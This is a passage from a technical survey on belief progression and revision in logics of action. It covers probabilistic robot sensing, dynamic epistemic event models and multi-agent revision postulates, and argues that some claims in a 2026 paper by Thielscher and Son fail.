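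A first-order description can still be too long. Forgetting m facts may require 2ᵐ copies of the description, so an action that forgets five facts can make it 32 times longer, and ten such actions can make it about 10¹⁵ times longer. In the blocks example, the agent already knows the old values of four of the five facts, so it needs at most two copies. Liu and Lakemeyer also identified a restricted kind of description and action for which progression is efficient.

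Moving a briefcase changes the location of everything in it, though the action names only the briefcase. First-order logic is still enough if the description mentions location only in simple rules, such as "everything red is in the office". This works because the move's effects depend only on what is in the briefcase, which the move doesn't change.

### Progressing ranks and probabilities

Schwering, Lakemeyer and Pagnucco did the same for ranked beliefs in 2015. Their agent only-believes a list of conditionals, and after each action she replaces it with a new list that yields her new beliefs. For sensing they used natural revision, which Craig Boutilier had proposed in the 1990s. It moves the most plausible states that fit the observation to the top of the ranking and keeps the others in the same order.

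Natural revision changes the ranking very little, which can be a drawback. In Schwering and Lakemeyer's version of the two rooms, the agent first sees that the light in her room is on. The most plausible states that fit have her in room 1, so only those move up. If she then learns that she is in room 2, she adopts the most plausible state in which that is true. Both lights are off in that state, although she has just seen that the light in her room is on. The theory of Shapiro and colleagues avoids this problem because the earlier reading has removed that state.

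Liu and Feng (2023), in *On the progression of belief*, gave a method for probabilities, extending a conference paper of 2021. Their agent's knowledge consists of an action theory and a probability for each combination of values of finitely many fluents. In their example, a robot is 1, 2 or 3 units from a wall, with probability 1/3 each. Its sonar is right with probability 0.8 and off by one in either direction with probability 0.1 each. An attempt to move forward 2 covers 2 units with probability 0.6, and 1 or 3 with probability 0.2 each, but the robot can't go through the wall. Starting from the same initial beliefs, the two actions give:

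| Distance | Initially | After a sonar reading of 2 | After trying to move forward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 4/15 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 1/15 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The robot can be 2 units away after moving only if it started at 3 and covered 1, which has probability 1/3 × 0.2 = 1/15. The theory of Bacchus and colleagues uses the same calculations. Liu and Feng add a proof that the new probabilities, together with the action theory, are *all* that the robot believes afterwards, so it can safely discard the old ones.

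The wall complicates this example when distances are continuous. All the starting points near the wall end up at a distance of exactly 0, so a smooth probability distribution acquires a spike there. To avoid this, Belle and Levesque's method for progressing continuous beliefs requires that the value before an action can be recovered from the value after it, which rules out the wall. Liu and Feng's method allows the wall but covers only discrete values.

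Neither solves the problem of surprise. If a reading has likelihood 0 in every state the robot gives weight to, all the new weights are 0 and the ratio is undefined. Liu and Feng's agent then believes everything, as Scherl and Levesque's agent does when it has no accessible situations left. A sensor that can return any value helps only partly, because a state with no initial weight never gains any. Liu and Feng suggest ranking sets of distributions, so that the agent has others to fall back on.

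### Agents who see different things

When there are several agents, a theory has to represent what each believes about the others as well as about the world. Dynamic epistemic logic does this with a Kripke model, a graph of possible worlds in which each agent has her own arrows, leading from each world to the worlds she considers possible there. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds her arrows lead to, and following b's arrows and then a's gives what b believes about a's beliefs. In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki represented actions by similar graphs, called event models. An event model consists of possible events, each with a precondition, and arrows showing which events each agent thinks may be taking place.

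We update the model by pairing each world w with each event e whose precondition is true at w. An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (w′, e′) if she has arrows from w to w′ and from e to e′.

Suppose a coin under a cup shows heads, and neither a nor b knows which side is up. Then a secretly looks. The possible events are "a sees heads", "a sees tails" and "nothing happens". The actual world is now (heads, a sees heads). From there, a's only arrow leads back to the same world, so he knows that the coin shows heads. All of b's arrows lead to (heads, nothing) and (tails, nothing), so he wrongly believes that a doesn't know. If a then announces that he knows which side is up, the update deletes both of these worlds, since a doesn't know in either. This leaves b with no arrows, so he believes every statement. Event models can thus give an agent a false belief that later updates cannot correct.

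Van Ditmarsch, Herzig and de Lima (2011) translated Reiter's solution to the frame problem into dynamic epistemic logic for theories without variables. A physical action becomes a simultaneous assignment that sets each fluent to the right side of its successor state axiom. For example, pressing the switch becomes on := ¬on. A sensing action becomes an announcement of the result. They also avoided the exponential growth of regressed formulas by giving each fluent a new name after each action, so that each axiom instance appears only once. Deciding whether a formula can be true is then as hard as in propositional logic when there is one agent, and harder when there are several.

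Fang and Liu (2013) dealt with mistakes by giving each agent a plausibility ordering of situations and another of actions. After an action, the agent ranks the resulting situations by how plausible the actions leading to them are, and uses the old ordering of situations only to break ties. In the coin example, b finds "nothing happens" more plausible than "a looks", so he still believes that a doesn't know. But the situations in which a looked remain in b's ordering, so b can turn to them when a announces that he knows.

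### Postulates for several agents

Programs that plan for several agents usually store only a Kripke model, without an ordering, and update it action by action. In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, Thielscher and Son (2026) asked how such a model should change when one agent comes to believe a formula. They adapted the AGM postulates and Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for successive revisions, comparing only agents' beliefs about the world, not their beliefs about each other's beliefs. They added a postulate that no other agent's beliefs become contradictory.

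Their simplest operation, full-meet revision, works in two ways:

- If φ is compatible with a's beliefs, remove a's arrows to worlds where φ is false. A copy of the old model ensures that the other agents don't notice.
- If it is not, discard the whole model, start from one in which nobody has any opinion about the world, and then add a's belief in φ.

They prove that this satisfies all the adapted AGM postulates, but it fails Darwiche and Pearl's postulate that earlier information should make no difference when new information contradicts it. Suppose that a and b both believe that the door is open and have no opinion about the lamp. If a learns that the lamp is off, both still believe that the door is open. If a first learns that the lamp is on and then that it is off, the second piece of news contradicts a's beliefs, and both agents lose their belief about the door, although b has heard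 nothing. This happens because the first revision deleted a's arrows to the worlds where the lamp is off, and a Kripke model has no record of which deleted arrows to restore.

A second operation uses event models and does not change the other agents' beliefs about the world. If φ is compatible with a's beliefs, the operation removes worlds as before. Otherwise, it makes φ true in each world that a considers possible. This operation fails the same postulate. Suppose a believes that exactly one of the book and the magazine is on the floor. If he learns that the book is not there, he concludes that the magazine is. If he first learns that the book is there and then that it is not, he ends up believing that neither is.

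Thielscher and Son state that a third operation, which always makes φ true in each world separately, satisfies every postulate. The book and magazine example contradicts this. The operation is an update, so when agent a learns that the book is on the floor, he has no opinion about the magazine. But the news was compatible with his beliefs, so the counterpart of AGM postulate 4 requires him to conclude that the magazine is not on the floor.

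The second operation has a similar fault, though Thielscher and Son state that it satisfies the AGM postulates. Suppose agent a believes that the lamp is off and that the door is open if and only if the window is open. If he learns that the lamp is on and then that the door is open, he concludes that the window is open. If he learns both facts at once, the operation makes them true in each world, and he has no opinion about the window. This violates the counterpart of AGM postulate 8.

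Thielscher and Son suggest that an ordering may be necessary after all. Baltag and Sonja Smets had already included one in their models in 2006, so that each agent's model determines in advance how she would revise her beliefs. The postulates also do not specify what agents should believe about each other. When agent a is surprised, full-meet revision makes agent b believe that a has no opinion about anything, and the postulates allow this.
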